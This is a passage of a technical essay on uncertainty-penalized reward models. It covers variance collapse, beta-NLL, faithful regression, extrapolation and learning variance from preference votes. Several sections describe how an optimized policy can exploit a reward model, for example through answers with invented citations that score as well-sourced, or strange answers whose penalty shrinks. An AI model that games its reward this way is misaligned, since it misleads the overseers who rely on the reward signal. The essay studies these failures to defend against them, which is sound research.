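Ratings offer no equally good basis for a floor. Rounding an opinion to a whole number adds a variance of only about 1/12, and disagreement between judges may add far more. A floor still limits the damage. In the opening example, a minimum standard deviation of 0.1 would cut the loss on the new answer from 1,245 to about 10. But every memorized answer would have exactly the minimum variance, so the penalty would again be constant. Priors and floors both work with a large backbone because they change only the output and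 the loss. They prevent tiny variances but don't make the variances informative.

### Early stopping and single-epoch training

Early stopping ends training before the network has memorized its labels. It works for both the mean and the variance only if the same stopping point suits both. The molecular results are evidence against this. Jordahn and colleagues stopped early based on the error of the mean on held-out data, but the mean kept improving after the variance had collapsed, so the best stopping point for the mean was too late for the variance.

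The networks for house prices and song years did much better, and the table shows that rescaling barely changed their losses. Jordahn and colleagues suggest that this is because training stopped very quickly, before the networks could fit their labels exactly. This is plausible, but the datasets and network designs also differed, and no experiment varied only the stopping point.

Developers usually train reward models for one epoch, a single pass through the data, which is a form of early stopping. During that pass, the network predicts each label before training on it. The variance head therefore learns from errors on new examples, which memorization has little chance to shrink. This is a good reason to expect the variance to collapse much less than in networks trained on the same molecules hundreds of times.

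The protection weakens when data repeat. If developers turn one judge's ranking of four answers into six pairs, each answer appears three times in a single epoch. Near-duplicate prompts and a second epoch have a similar effect. Variance collapse is thus a serious objection to a reward model trained repeatedly on a small dataset, but a weaker one to a model that sees each of many varied answers once. A developer with held-out ratings can check for collapse by dividing each squared error by its predicted variance. The average should be near 1, but in the opening example the ratio is 2,500.

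### Fitting the variance on held-out data

The most direct remedy is to train the variance on labels that were not used to train the mean. Nix and Weigend split their data in half, trained the mean on one half, froze it, and trained the variance on the squared errors in the other. They warned that using the same half for both could seriously underestimate the variance. Finally, they trained both outputs together on a new split. On simulated data with known noise, 67.0% of new errors fell within one predicted standard deviation, close to the 68.3% expected of a normal distribution. The match was worse on the laser data, where 88.0% of new errors fell within two standard deviations, compared with 95.4% for a normal distribution.

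Fitting the variance head on held-out ratings also teaches it to include the mean's errors on new answers of the same kind, because the frozen mean can't adjust to those ratings. The head still can't separate these errors from disagreement among judges, but its estimate is closer to the quantity the penalty should use.

Jordahn and colleagues adapted the method to large pretrained networks. They freeze the network, use held-out data to fit a separate linear variance head to the internal representation at each layer, and average the resulting distributions. On U₀ this gave a test loss of −3.46, compared with −2.93 for joint training followed by rescaling. For a related energy, fitting the heads on 200 held-out molecules, about 0.2% of the size of the training set, was enough to beat the jointly trained networks.

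They also tested two chemistry models pretrained on 100 million molecules or more, using 10,000 held-out molecules to fit the new heads and 10,000 to test them. Compared with the best constant variance, the new heads lowered the loss from 0.290 to −1.36 for one model and from −0.354 to −1.94 for the other. Running the held-out and test molecules through each network took about 12 GPU hours, and fitting the heads took about one hour on a single processor core. Of the remedies tested, this one has the best evidence for a large pretrained backbone, although that evidence comes from chemistry models rather than reward models.

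The layer where the variance head attaches can matter a great deal. Reward models normally compute both the mean and the variance from the last layer, which in several of these experiments was among the worst places to fit a variance. A network trained only to predict a mean may discard information about the noise, or keep it in a form that a linear head can't use. Suppose the average rating depends only on whether an answer is correct, while disagreement depends on its tone. The network can then predict the average without keeping any information about tone in its last layer. But in the pretrained chemistry model built from transformer blocks, which language models also use, every layer worked about equally well. The problem may therefore be smaller for reward models, and a developer can check by fitting heads at several layers.

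Holding out labelled data leaves less for fitting the mean. The method also relies on the held-out answers resembling those the reward model will later score. They do at the start of policy training, when both sets of answers can come from the same policy, but the resemblance weakens as the policy changes.

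## Why hard examples are left badly fitted

Variance collapse ruins the variance but can leave the mean accurate. Joint training can also leave the mean badly wrong on some examples, with a large predicted variance accounting for the errors. This happens because the Gaussian NLL gives the examples that the network fits worst the least influence on further training.

### Inverse-variance weighting

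Training changes a network's weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The pull of one rating on the predicted mean is the derivative of its loss with respect to that mean. For a rating z, a predicted mean μ and a predicted variance v, the loss is ½ log v + (z − μ)²/(2v). Only the second term contains μ, and its derivative is

∂L/∂μ = (μ − z) / v

For squared error, ½(z − μ)², the derivative is just μ − z. The NLL therefore divides each error by the predicted variance, which is called inverse-variance weighting. The derivative with respect to the variance is

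∂L/∂v = (v − (z − μ)²) / (2v²)

This is negative when the squared error exceeds v, so a training step then raises the variance.

Averaged over many ratings of one answer, the first derivative is zero only when μ equals the average rating, whatever v is. The NLL and squared error therefore have the same best mean, but the choice between them affects how training approaches that mean and whether it gets there.

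Suppose that early in training the network fits one kind of answer well and another badly. On the badly fitted kind, large errors raise the predicted variance, which shrinks the gradient on the predicted mean. The mean then hardly improves, so the errors and the variance stay large. The table shows this for one example of each kind, with variances equal to the squared errors. Its last row shows beta-NLL, a modified loss explained below.

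| | Easy example | Hard example | Hard pull ÷ easy pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.1 | 1 | |
| Predicted variance | 0.01 | 1 | |
| Pull under squared error | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Pull under the NLL | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Pull under beta-NLL, beta = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the variance matches the squared error, an example's pull under the NLL is one divided by the size of its error. If training cuts the easy example's error to 0.01 and its variance falls to match, that example pulls with a strength of 100, while the hard one still pulls with a strength of 1. Variance collapse on easy examples worsens this imbalance, and a variance floor limits it. With a floor of 0.01, an error on an example with variance 1 counts at least a hundredth as much as an equal error on any other example.

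Sluijterman and colleagues give a small example in which training can settle on the wrong mean. The data are 100 numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and another 100 from one with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.1. The model has a separate variance for each group but only one mean for both, like a network that can't yet tell the groups apart. The loss has two local minima, at means near 2 and 5. At each, the model fits one group closely and gives the other a large variance. The minimum near 5 is better, with an average loss of about −0.10 compared with 0.70, but gradient descent that starts near 2 stays there. Squared error has a single minimum, at about 3.5.

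### A sine curve and a sliding object

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) showed the effect on a simple problem in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*. They took 1,000 points from a sine curve of height 0.4, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and trained a small network to predict the curve. With squared error, the network reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates. With the NLL, it still missed part of the curve after ten million updates.

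They then tried other optimizer settings for two million updates each. None brought the root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared error) below 0.1. A fit limited only by the noise would reach 0.01, while a flat line through the middle of the curve gives about 0.28.

The network first learns roughly the best straight line, and the variance grows to match the errors around that line. Errors above and below the line cancel, so it stays straight until a chance asymmetry lets the network fit a few waves at one end. The variance shrinks there, and those points then dominate the gradient.

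According to Seitzer and colleagues, dividing by v has the same effect on the mean as using squared error on a dataset where each point appears with probability proportional to 1/v. With 1,000 points, uniform sampling would give each a probability of 1 in 1,000. In the badly fitted region, the effective probability fell to about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times lower.

Seitzer and colleagues found the same pattern in ObjectSlide, a simulation in which an agent slides an object along a line and the network predicts how far the object moves at each step. The network trained with the NLL predicted easy steps very accurately, but it left a long tail of steps with large errors and high predicted variance. They found that these ignored steps were the most important ones to get right, because they captured the non-trivial physical interactions. The RMSE was 0.0192 with the NLL and 0.0068 with squared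 error.

In an invented example, judges rate long proofs 5 if they are correct and 1 if a step fails, and half of the proofs are correct. A reward model that can't yet check proofs predicts a mean of 3 and a variance of 4 for all of them. For simple factual answers, its typical error is 0.5 and its predicted variance is 0.25. Under squared error, a proof pulls on the predicted mean four times as strongly as a factual answer does, but under the NLL it pulls only a quarter as strongly. Training would therefore mostly refine the scores of factual answers.

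If the model never learns to check proofs, each proof gets a penalized reward of 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2, while a mediocre factual answer with a mean of 3 gets about 2.94. The policy learns to avoid proofs, including correct ones that deserve a 5. The check for variance collapse wouldn't reveal this problem, because the squared errors match the predicted variance exactly, even though joint training may have caused those errors.

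### Warm-up and beta-NLL

The oldest remedy is a warm-up, which Nix and Weigend recommended in the 1990s. The developer holds the variance constant while the network learns the mean, then trains both. Sluijterman and colleagues reproduced the failure on the sine curve and found that a warm-up fixed it. Regularizing the variance more strongly than the mean also worked, even without a warm-up. But a warm-up helps only with what the network learns during that period. If the reward model still can't check proofs when the warm-up ends, its variance on proofs can rise and the feedback loop can start.

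Seitzer and colleagues instead changed the weighting throughout training. Their loss, beta-NLL, multiplies each example's NLL by v^b, where b is a number between 0 and 1. (They call it beta, but it has nothing to do with the β of the KL penalty.) Training treats this factor as a constant, so the network can't lower the loss by changing it. The derivative with respect to the mean becomes

(μ − z) / v^(1 − b)

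Setting b = 0 gives the ordinary NLL, and b = 1 gives the same gradient for the mean as squared error. At b = 0.5, each error is divided by the predicted standard deviation, so if the variances match the squared errors, every example's gradient for the mean has the same size, as in the table above.

With b = 0.5 the network fitted the sine curve without difficulty. On ObjectSlide the RMSE fell to 0.0064, slightly better than with squared error, and the likelihood improved too. Seitzer and colleagues also compared many losses on 12 standard regression datasets and counted how often each was statistically indistinguishable from the best.

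| Loss | Best or tied on accuracy | Best or tied on likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | 5 | 3 |
| Beta-NLL, b = 0.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Beta-NLL, b = 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Squared error | 12 | – |

Beta-NLL is easy to implement and requires no extra computation, but it recovers only part of the lost accuracy, and the developer has to choose b. It can also make the predicted distributions worse. In a test on estimating depth from photographs, b = 0.5 reduced the RMSE from 0.385 to 0.379 but lowered the log-likelihood from −4.52 to −7.50.

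### Faithful regression

Beta-NLL with b = 1 corrects the pull on the mean, but the variance head still sends its own gradient into the backbone. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022) address both in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*. They call a network faithful if adding a variance head doesn't make its mean less accurate, and they achieve this with two changes:

1. Multiply the gradient for the mean by the predicted variance. This cancels the division by v and leaves the gradient of squared error.
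2. Block the variance head's gradient from reaching the backbone, so that only the mean shapes the shared representation.

The backbone and mean head then receive the same updates as in a network with no variance head. If both networks start from the same weights and train on the examples in the same order, their mean predictions are identical at every step.

Stirn and colleagues tested the changes separately and together on 11 datasets. The table gives the RMSE on three of them, with targets scaled so that always predicting the average would give an RMSE of about 1.

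| Training method | Naval engines | Yacht drag | Red wine ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, no variance head | 0.025 | 0.023 | 0.769 |
| NLL | 0.533 | 0.657 | 0.769 |
| Beta-NLL, b = 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.023 | 0.769 |
| Beta-NLL, b = 1 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.767 |
| First change only | 0.207 | 0.135 | 0.773 |
| Second change only | 0.581 | 0.454 | 0.769 |
| Both changes | 0.025 | 0.023 | 0.769 |

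On the naval data, training with the NLL made the typical error more than 20 times larger. The first change alone removed much of that increase but far from all of it, so a variance head can make the predicted mean less accurate just by altering the backbone.

One drawback of faithful regression is that its mean can never be more accurate than that of a network without a variance head. The variance gradient sometimes improves the mean, but faithful regression can't benefit from this. In predicting how well a gene-silencing tool works, for example, beta-NLL with b = 0.5 had an RMSE of 0.272, compared with 0.279 for the faithful network.

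The other cost is that the variance head can only use features the backbone learned for the mean. In *Effective Bayesian Heteroscedastic Regression with Deep Neural Networks*, Immer, Palumbo and colleagues (2023) used rotated images of handwritten digits to test this. The network had to predict the angle of rotation, and the label noise depended on the digit, with a standard deviation of 1 degree for a zero and 100 degrees for a nine. The network had to recognize the digit to predict the variance, but not to predict the mean. After training, a simple classifier could identify the digit from the last layer 51.3% of the time for the faithful network and 71.6% for a network trained with beta-NLL (b = 0.5).

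On a version with pictures of clothing, the faithful network had an RMSE of 51.8 degrees, about the same as always guessing zero. A network with constant variance had an RMSE of 18.7 degrees. The guarantee compares networks trained in the same way, and these two had different regularization, so the result doesn't contradict it. The result does show that the guarantee doesn't protect against a badly trained mean.

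### When down-weighting is right

If high variance comes from real noise, dividing by it improves the estimate. Suppose two measurements of the same quantity have error variances of 1 and 4. Their plain average has an error variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, which is worse than using the better measurement alone. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives 1/(1 + ¼) = 0.8. Sluijterman and colleagues point out more generally that, with enough data, no other consistent estimator has a lower variance than maximum likelihood. For a reward model, ratings that vary wildly between judges are weaker evidence of what makes an answer good, so they should count for less.

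The feedback loop is a risk of training with the NLL, but it doesn't always occur. On the rotated digits, where the noise was real and varied greatly, training with the ordinary NLL gave an RMSE of 19.0 degrees for the predicted angle, compared with 20.7 and 21.5 for beta-NLL with b = 0.5 and b = 1. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) found that the NLL gave more accurate predictions than squared error in a physics problem, even on data without noise.

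The defence depends on the variance measuring noise. Sluijterman and colleagues add that when the estimate of the mean is still poor, the weighting gives more weight to regions the network already predicts accurately, which may not be the regions with little noise.

The loss doesn't distinguish the two cases because it depends only on the size of the error and the predicted variance. If the earlier example also included poems that split the judges, with half the ratings 5 and half 1, the reward model would again predict a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, and miss every rating by 2. The poems and proofs would then have identical losses and gradients with respect to the predicted mean and variance. Yet more training could improve only the predictions for the proofs, by teaching the model to tell correct proofs from incorrect ones.

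Repeated ratings of the same answer would distinguish the proofs from the poems, because judges would agree about each proof and disagree about each poem. But the loss treats every rating separately. Stirn and colleagues use repeated measurements to estimate the noise. They train one network on the raw measurements and another on the averages, which contain less noise, then subtract the second network's variances from the first's.

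A developer who has only one rating per answer can still train a second reward model on squared error and compare the two models' accuracy on held-out answers with high predicted variance. If the second model is more accurate on these answers, at least some of the variance was due to difficulty. If it is no better, the ratings may be noisy, or the answers may be too hard for both models.

### Later comparisons

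By 2026 these methods had become standard baselines. For example, *CAAL* (2026), a paper on predicting atmospheric properties, includes both beta-NLL and faithful regression. No method is consistently best, and the results depend heavily on regularization and on when training stops.

Wong-Toi and colleagues found beta-NLL unstable in the large, flexible networks they studied. On a concrete-strength dataset, its mean squared error averaged 15 over six runs, compared with 0.11 for their tuned penalties on the mean and precision. Immer and colleagues proposed having the network output μ/v and −1/(2v) instead of μ and v, which makes the loss convex in the two outputs. They combined this with a Bayesian method that sets the regularization automatically. Most of the gain on the clothing images came from the regularization. With the Bayesian method, the RMSE was 18.3 degrees for the ordinary outputs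 and 18.1 for the new ones. When a conventional search chose the regularization, the RMSE for the new outputs was 24.3 degrees.

The strongest challenge comes from Jordahn and colleagues, who compared the NLL, beta-NLL, faithful regression and other methods and saw no sign of the optimization problem. When predicting age from photographs, every method had an average error between 4.86 and 4.90 years. They decided when to stop training by tracking the error of the predicted mean. They suspect that earlier studies used the held-out NLL instead, which can stop training before the mean is accurate.

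This could explain part of the damage in earlier work, since Seitzer and colleagues selected their ObjectSlide networks by held-out likelihood. It can't explain the poor fit to the sine curve, which persisted after ten million updates. Jordahn and colleagues also found that faithful regression, which protects the mean, had a worse test NLL than ordinary joint training on all ten molecular properties, even after rescaling.

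### How severe the problem is for reward models

The feedback loop is strongest when the easy examples have almost no noise. On the sine curve, a flat line has an average squared error of 0.08 and the noise has a variance of 0.0001, so the weights can differ by a factor of 800. The difference is smaller for ratings from 1 to 5. Their variance around the best constant prediction can't exceed 4, so if even the clearest answers have a variance of 0.25, the weights differ by a factor of at most 16. The red wine data, which are also human quality ratings, fit this reasoning because the NLL had no effect on accuracy there.

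A reward model also starts from a pretrained language model, whose features may already separate answers that a small untrained network would confuse. But a single epoch leaves little time for training to return to the kinds of answer it has neglected, and variance collapse on the easy answers would remove the limit of 16. Experiments on reward models are needed to show whether likelihood training makes them less accurate.

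The most direct remedy for variance collapse is to freeze the mean and then fit the variance head on held-out ratings. This also avoids the risk that the learned variance leaves hard examples badly fitted, because the variance then has no effect on the mean.

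## What the predicted variance does on unfamiliar answers

Fitting the variance on held-out ratings can make it accurate for answers like those in the training data. The third premise is that the variance also rises on unfamiliar answers, but the Gaussian NLL doesn't constrain it there. Two reward models with identical outputs on the rated answers have the same loss, even if one predicts a variance of 100 everywhere else and the other predicts 0.01. The variance a model predicts on unfamiliar answers depends on its architecture and on the features it learned from the training answers.

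### Two linear heads on one representation

In the usual design, both heads read the same vector h, the network's last internal representation of the prompt and answer:

μ = a·h + c  and  log σ² = b·h + d

Here a and b are the two heads' weights, c and d are constants, and the dot is the inner product. The mean rises fastest when h moves in the direction of a. If a has length 1, moving h a distance t in that direction raises the mean by t and changes log σ² by t(a·b). So the variance grows if a·b is positive and shrinks if it is negative.

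In this example, a = (0.6, 0.8), the answer has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and the penalty coefficient λ is again 0.25. A variance head with b = (0.5, 0.5) has a·b = 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and one with b = (0.5, −1) has a·b = 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5.

| Distance moved along a | Mean | Variance if a·b = 0.7 | Penalized reward | Variance if a·b = −0.5 | Penalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.75 | 1 | 1.75 |
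| 3 | 5 | 8.2 | 2.96 | 0.22 | 4.94 |
| 6 | 8 | 66.7 | −8.67 | 0.05 | 7.99 |

If the sign is positive, the penalty eventually exceeds the gain in the mean and stops the policy from moving toward stranger answers. If it is negative, the penalty shrinks as answers get stranger, and the penalized reward soon nearly equals the ordinary one.

Even with the positive sign, the penalty blocks only the most direct route to a higher mean. With b = (0.5, 0.5), moving h by (−1, 1) raises the mean by 0.2 and leaves the variance unchanged. Fifteen such moves bring the mean to 5 with the variance still at 1, for a penalized reward of 4.75. A route that raises the mean without changing the variance exists unless b points exactly the same way as a. In a representation with 4,096 entries, two randomly chosen directions are nearly perpendicular, so this route would be hardly longer than the direct one. However,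 trained heads aren't random, and a policy can reach only those representations that some text produces. Most language models also rescale the last representation to a roughly fixed length, which limits how far h can move.

Rating labels give a reason to expect the bad sign. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings with an average of m have a variance of at most (5 − m)(m − 1), which is 4 at m = 3 but only 0.76 at m = 4.8. If most training answers score in the upper half of the scale, judges will tend to agree more about the better ones, and the variance head can learn that a higher mean goes with a lower variance. It would then predict the lowest variance for answers that score higher than anything in the training data. A developer can check for this by computing a·b from the trained weights, or by plotting the predicted variance against the predicted mean for answers from the current policy.

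Jordahn and colleagues point out a more basic limit on a linear head, which can't output a variance that grows in every direction away from a region. If log σ² rises when h moves one way, it falls by the same amount when h moves equally far the opposite way. A linear head therefore can't predict high variance for every answer that is far from the training data.

### A curve with noise, and four remedies

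Separate networks for the mean and the variance don't solve the problem. Detlefsen and colleagues fitted separate networks to the 500 points mentioned earlier. They drew x uniformly between 0 and 10 and set y to x·sin x plus noise whose standard deviation grew with x from 0.3 to about 3. Outside this range, the predicted mean was poor, but the predicted variance didn't increase. In a second experiment, they trained a generative model on points forming two crescents. Its variance was low near the data and arbitrary elsewhere, high in some unfamiliar regions and low in others.

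They proposed four changes:

1. Build each training batch from neighbouring points, so that several labels inform each local variance. Each point's loss is reweighted by its chance of selection, which keeps the overall loss unbiased.
2. Never update the mean and the variance in the same step. Each is trained with the other held fixed.
3. Predict a distribution over the variance instead of one value. The likelihood then becomes a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one and is more robust when labels are few.
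4. Force the variance towards a chosen value η far from the data.

The fourth change is the one that addresses the third premise. The network learns a set of points that represent the training data, and δ is the distance from a new input to the nearest of them. The output is

(1 − ν(δ)) · σ² + ν(δ) · η

where ν rises from about 0.001 at zero distance to 1 far away.

On the toy problem, this combined method was the only one of six to follow the changing noise, avoid underestimating it and predict high variance outside the data. It had the best or tied-best held-out likelihood on 10 of 13 standard regression datasets, while the ordinary mean-variance network was worst on 12. On concrete-strength data, the average log-likelihood rose from −4.23 to −1.78.

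These scores are weak evidence about extrapolation, though, because the test data came from the same source as the training data. When Detlefsen and colleagues tried the changes one at a time on four datasets, the neighbouring batches and the robust likelihood helped most. The evidence for the fourth change comes mainly from the toy curve and the crescents, which both have few enough dimensions to plot.

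A reward model could use the same formula, but the developer would have to choose η, which caps the penalty. With η = 8 and λ = 0.25, the penalty approaches 2 points far from the data, so an answer overrated by 3 points still scores 1 point above its true worth. The formula also needs a distance between answers. Detlefsen and colleagues warn that Euclidean distances are often unreliable in high dimensions. For text, it is natural to measure distance in the representation h, but h may have lost the relevant differences between answers.

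### Tests on unfamiliar inputs

Jordahn and colleagues trained networks on one collection of small molecules and tested whether the predicted variance could distinguish 10,000 molecules taken from a different collection. The table shows the AUROC, which here is the chance that an unfamiliar molecule gets a larger variance than a familiar one.

| Property predicted | Joint training | Faithful regression | Heads fitted on held-out data |
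|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital energy (HOMO) | 0.680 | 0.399 | 0.867 |
| Zero-point vibrational energy | 0.760 | 0.556 | 0.812 |
| Internal energy (U₀) | 0.914 | 0.649 | 0.709 |
| Heat capacity | 0.895 | 0.796 | 0.958 |

Every row uses the same molecules and differs only in the property being predicted. The variance detects unfamiliar molecules extremely well for some properties and poorly for others. For one property, unfamiliar molecules tended to get a smaller variance than familiar ones, though the 0.399 is an average over three runs that varied widely. A developer could not have known from the familiar data which case to expect.

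In the U₀ row, the heads fitted on held-out data were much worse than joint training at flagging unfamiliar molecules, even though they had looked like the best remedy for variance collapse. A held-out head on the last layer alone had an AUROC of 0.627, compared with 0.845 for a single head that used every layer. AUROC measures only the order of the variances, so joint training could score 0.914 with variances that rise far too little for a penalty to have any effect.

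In other work too, the size of the predicted variance is a separate problem from whether it rises. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (Haq, 2025) proposes checking both that the variance rises under a shift and that it keeps pace with the squared error. On the harder shifts, the paper's own method raised the variance, but by too little. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested three existing methods on extrapolating a noisy straight line beyond the training range. One predicted too little variance there, and the other two predicted too much.

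Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence for the premise in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They found that as inputs become less familiar, a network's outputs often drift towards one constant, close to the best prediction it could make without seeing the input. For the Gaussian NLL, that constant is the mean and variance of all the training labels. This variance is usually larger than the variance for any single input, so the predicted variance rises. It rose in networks that predicted people's ages from photographs as the photographs became more blurred. Similar drift appeared with other losses on eight datasets in all, including one of product reviews.

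Kang and colleagues trace this to the later layers. Unfamiliar inputs match the patterns in the weights less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer and the constants largely determine the output. In the notation above, a·h and b·h approach zero, leaving c and d.

They also report two exceptions. When they altered images of digits to fool a classifier, the signal grew instead of shrinking, and the outputs moved away from the constant. When they added speckled noise to the photographs of faces, the network predicted higher ages, perhaps because the rough texture resembled wrinkles.

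For reward models, the exceptions matter more than the rule. Suppose the training ratings average 3 with a variance of 1.5. If the prediction for a strange answer drifts all the way to the constant, its mean is 3, so a policy that can already write answers scoring 4 gains nothing by producing it, with or without a penalty on variance. The strange answers that a policy learns to produce are those whose predicted mean stayed high. Like the speckled faces, they contain something that the network processes as a familiar feature, so we can't count on their predicted variance drifting towards the constant.

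### When the representation loses the difference

If two answers have the same representation h, both heads give them the same mean and the same variance, whatever the heads' weights and however many layers are added to the variance head. Suppose judges liked answers with citations, and nearly all the cited works in the training data were real. A network can predict those ratings from the presence of citations without encoding whether the works exist. If it does, an answer with invented citations has the same representation as a well-sourced one and gets the same high mean and low variance.

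Researchers call this feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes it for networks topped with a Gaussian process, a model that is confident only near its training data. If the network maps an unfamiliar input to the same features as familiar ones, the Gaussian process will be confident about it too. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that training allows this because discarding much of the input can improve performance on the training distribution. Accuracy doesn't reveal whether features have collapsed. In *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022), two small networks both classified about 99% of points correctly, but only one kept the features of the two classes well apart.

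Jordahn and colleagues argue that networks with separate outputs for the mean and the variance are particularly prone to overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. If a classifier's output changes smoothly from "certainly good" to "certainly bad", it has to pass through 50%, which indicates uncertainty about the inputs in between. A mean that changes smoothly from 5 to 1 passes through 3, but a mean of 3 doesn't indicate uncertainty, and the predicted variance can stay tiny throughout.

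### Would a pretrained language model do better?

Feature collapse is plausibly less severe in a reward model, because the model inherits its features from a pretrained language model. Predicting text of every kind requires telling subjects, languages and styles apart, and one pass through the preference data may erase little of this ability. The small networks in many collapse experiments were not pretrained in this way.

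Evidence from reward models themselves is mixed. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested whether simple detectors could spot altered answers, such as those with an added safety warning, in a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Detectors using the model's raw features did little better than chance on kinds of alteration they hadn't been fitted to. Detectors using a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the same internal representation as a long list of rarely active features, did much better. So the representation contained the difference, but not in a form that a simple head could pick up.

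Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, used GPT-4 to label answers that exploited the reward model, then examined where those answers lay among the model's representations. Unusual representations reliably marked exploitation in a model trained to discard information irrelevant to preferences, but not in a standard reward model. This complicates the account of collapse, because the model that discarded more information separated the bad answers better. However, the comparison with the standard model relies on two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances.

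Pretraining can also cause the errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained language models from five random seeds and trained five reward models from each. The reward models were about equally accurate on familiar comparisons. But when one reward model picked the best of several answers, reward models from the same pretraining run rated its choice more highly than those from other runs did. Some of the overrating therefore seems to come from features shared by models from the same run, and a variance head uses those features too.

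Even if the representation perfectly separates unfamiliar answers from the training answers, training may not teach the variance head to give them a higher variance. Suppose one entry of h is 0 for every training answer and 5 for answers in some new style. The gradient for the variance head's weight on that entry is multiplied by the entry, so it is zero throughout training and the weight stays at its random starting value. A starting weight of 0.1 multiplies the variance of the new answers by 1.65, and a weight of −0.1 multiplies it by 0.61.

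A developer can test separation and variance independently. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) tests separation by estimating how densely the training representations fill the region around each answer, then comparing the values for familiar and unfamiliar answers. If the two sets of values don't overlap, the features haven't collapsed. Overlap is inconclusive, since two different regions can be equally dense. To test the variance, the developer needs fresh human ratings of the policy's answers at several stages of optimization, to check whether the predicted variance grows with the squared error. Several training runs are necessary, given how much the molecular results varied. Trying the reward model on an unfamiliar subject, as some designers of variance heads have done, takes less work but is a less demanding test, because nobody selected those answers for their high scores.

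## What comparisons between answers reveal about variance

Most preference data record only which of two answers a judge preferred, so developers can't use the Gaussian NLL, which needs numerical ratings. The fourth premise is that many such votes still determine a mean and a variance for every answer, or at least which answers the penalty favours.

### Two likelihoods for votes

To train a variance head on votes, developers need a formula for the probability of each vote. The older of the two formulas in use goes back to Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 modelled a judge's impression of an option as its true value plus normally distributed noise. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) gives the basic version, in which the noise has the same variance for every option. A variance head lets the variance differ between answers.

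The judge's impression of answer 1 is then a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², and similarly for answer 2. If the two draws are independent, their difference is also normal, with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂². The judge picks answer 1 when the difference is positive, so

P(1 beats 2) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained their mean-and-variance model with this likelihood.

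The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM) of Sun and colleagues keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and averages it over the uncertain rewards. Only the difference z between the two rewards matters, so the double average reduces to a single one:

P(1 beats 2) = E[1 / (1 + exp(−z))], where z is normal with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂²

This average has no simple formula, so they estimate it by sampling values of z.

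### How votes can carry information about variance

Suppose a dull answer and a divisive answer both have a mean of 0, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 3. Votes between them split evenly whatever their variances, because their means are equal. But a good answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 beats the dull answer 99.8% of the time and the divisive one only 74% of the time. Comparisons with a third answer can therefore show which of the two is divisive.

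Siththaranjan and colleagues confirmed this in a synthetic test. Each option was a number *a* between 0 and 1. Every judge valued options below 0.8 at *a*, but from 0.8 upwards, half the judges valued them at 2*a* and half at zero. A model trained on votes alone correctly predicted high variance for the options above 0.8. The conditions were favourable, though, because any option could be compared with any other, whereas preference data rarely compare answers to different prompts.

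### Why votes leave the scale open

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if unlimited data from it would be enough to recover a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. Fang and colleagues prove that the votes leave two things undetermined in the Thurstone model with learned variances:

1. Adding a constant b to every mean changes no win probability, because b cancels in μ₁ − μ₂.
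2. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by a positive constant c changes no win probability either. The numerator becomes c(μ₁ − μ₂), the denominator becomes √(c²σ₁² + c²σ₂²) = c√(σ₁² + σ₂²), and c cancels.

The shift is harmless because it adds the same amount to every penalized reward. But the scaling can change which answer wins, as the following example shows for a penalty of 0.2 times the variance.

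| | Mean | Standard deviation | Penalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Answer 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Answer 1, all values doubled | 6 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Answer 2, all values doubled | 4 | 2 | 3.2 |

Answer 1 beats answer 2 in 67% of votes under both sets of values, so the two sets have the same likelihood. But with the penalty applied, answer 1 ranks higher before the doubling and answer 2 ranks higher after it. Two training runs could therefore fit the votes equally well and lead to opposite choices.

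In general, the penalized reward after scaling is

cμ − λc²σ² = c(μ − cλσ²)

so doubling all the values has the same effect on the ranking as doubling λ. A value of λ that worked for one trained reward model may be much too strong or too weak for the next.

A developer can remove this dependence in two ways. One is to divide the rewards by the spread of the predicted means over a fixed set of answers, which cancels c. The other is to penalize the standard deviation instead of the variance. Since cμ − kcσ = c(μ − kσ), the ranking is the same for every c. Ranking answers by a low percentile, as in the jailbreak experiment, penalizes the standard deviation in this way.

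Neither precaution fully solves the problem if the scale differs between prompts. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that when each prompt has its own noise level, multiplying a prompt's rewards and noise by the same factor doesn't change any win probability, and this factor can differ between prompts. Dividing by an overall spread doesn't cancel these factors. A penalty on the standard deviation preserves the ranking within each prompt, but a prompt with a large factor has large reward differences, so reinforcement learning changes the policy more on that prompt. A reward model uses the same weights for all prompts, so the factors can't vary freely, but the correct factors don't give a higher likelihood.

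### Too few probabilities for too many unknowns

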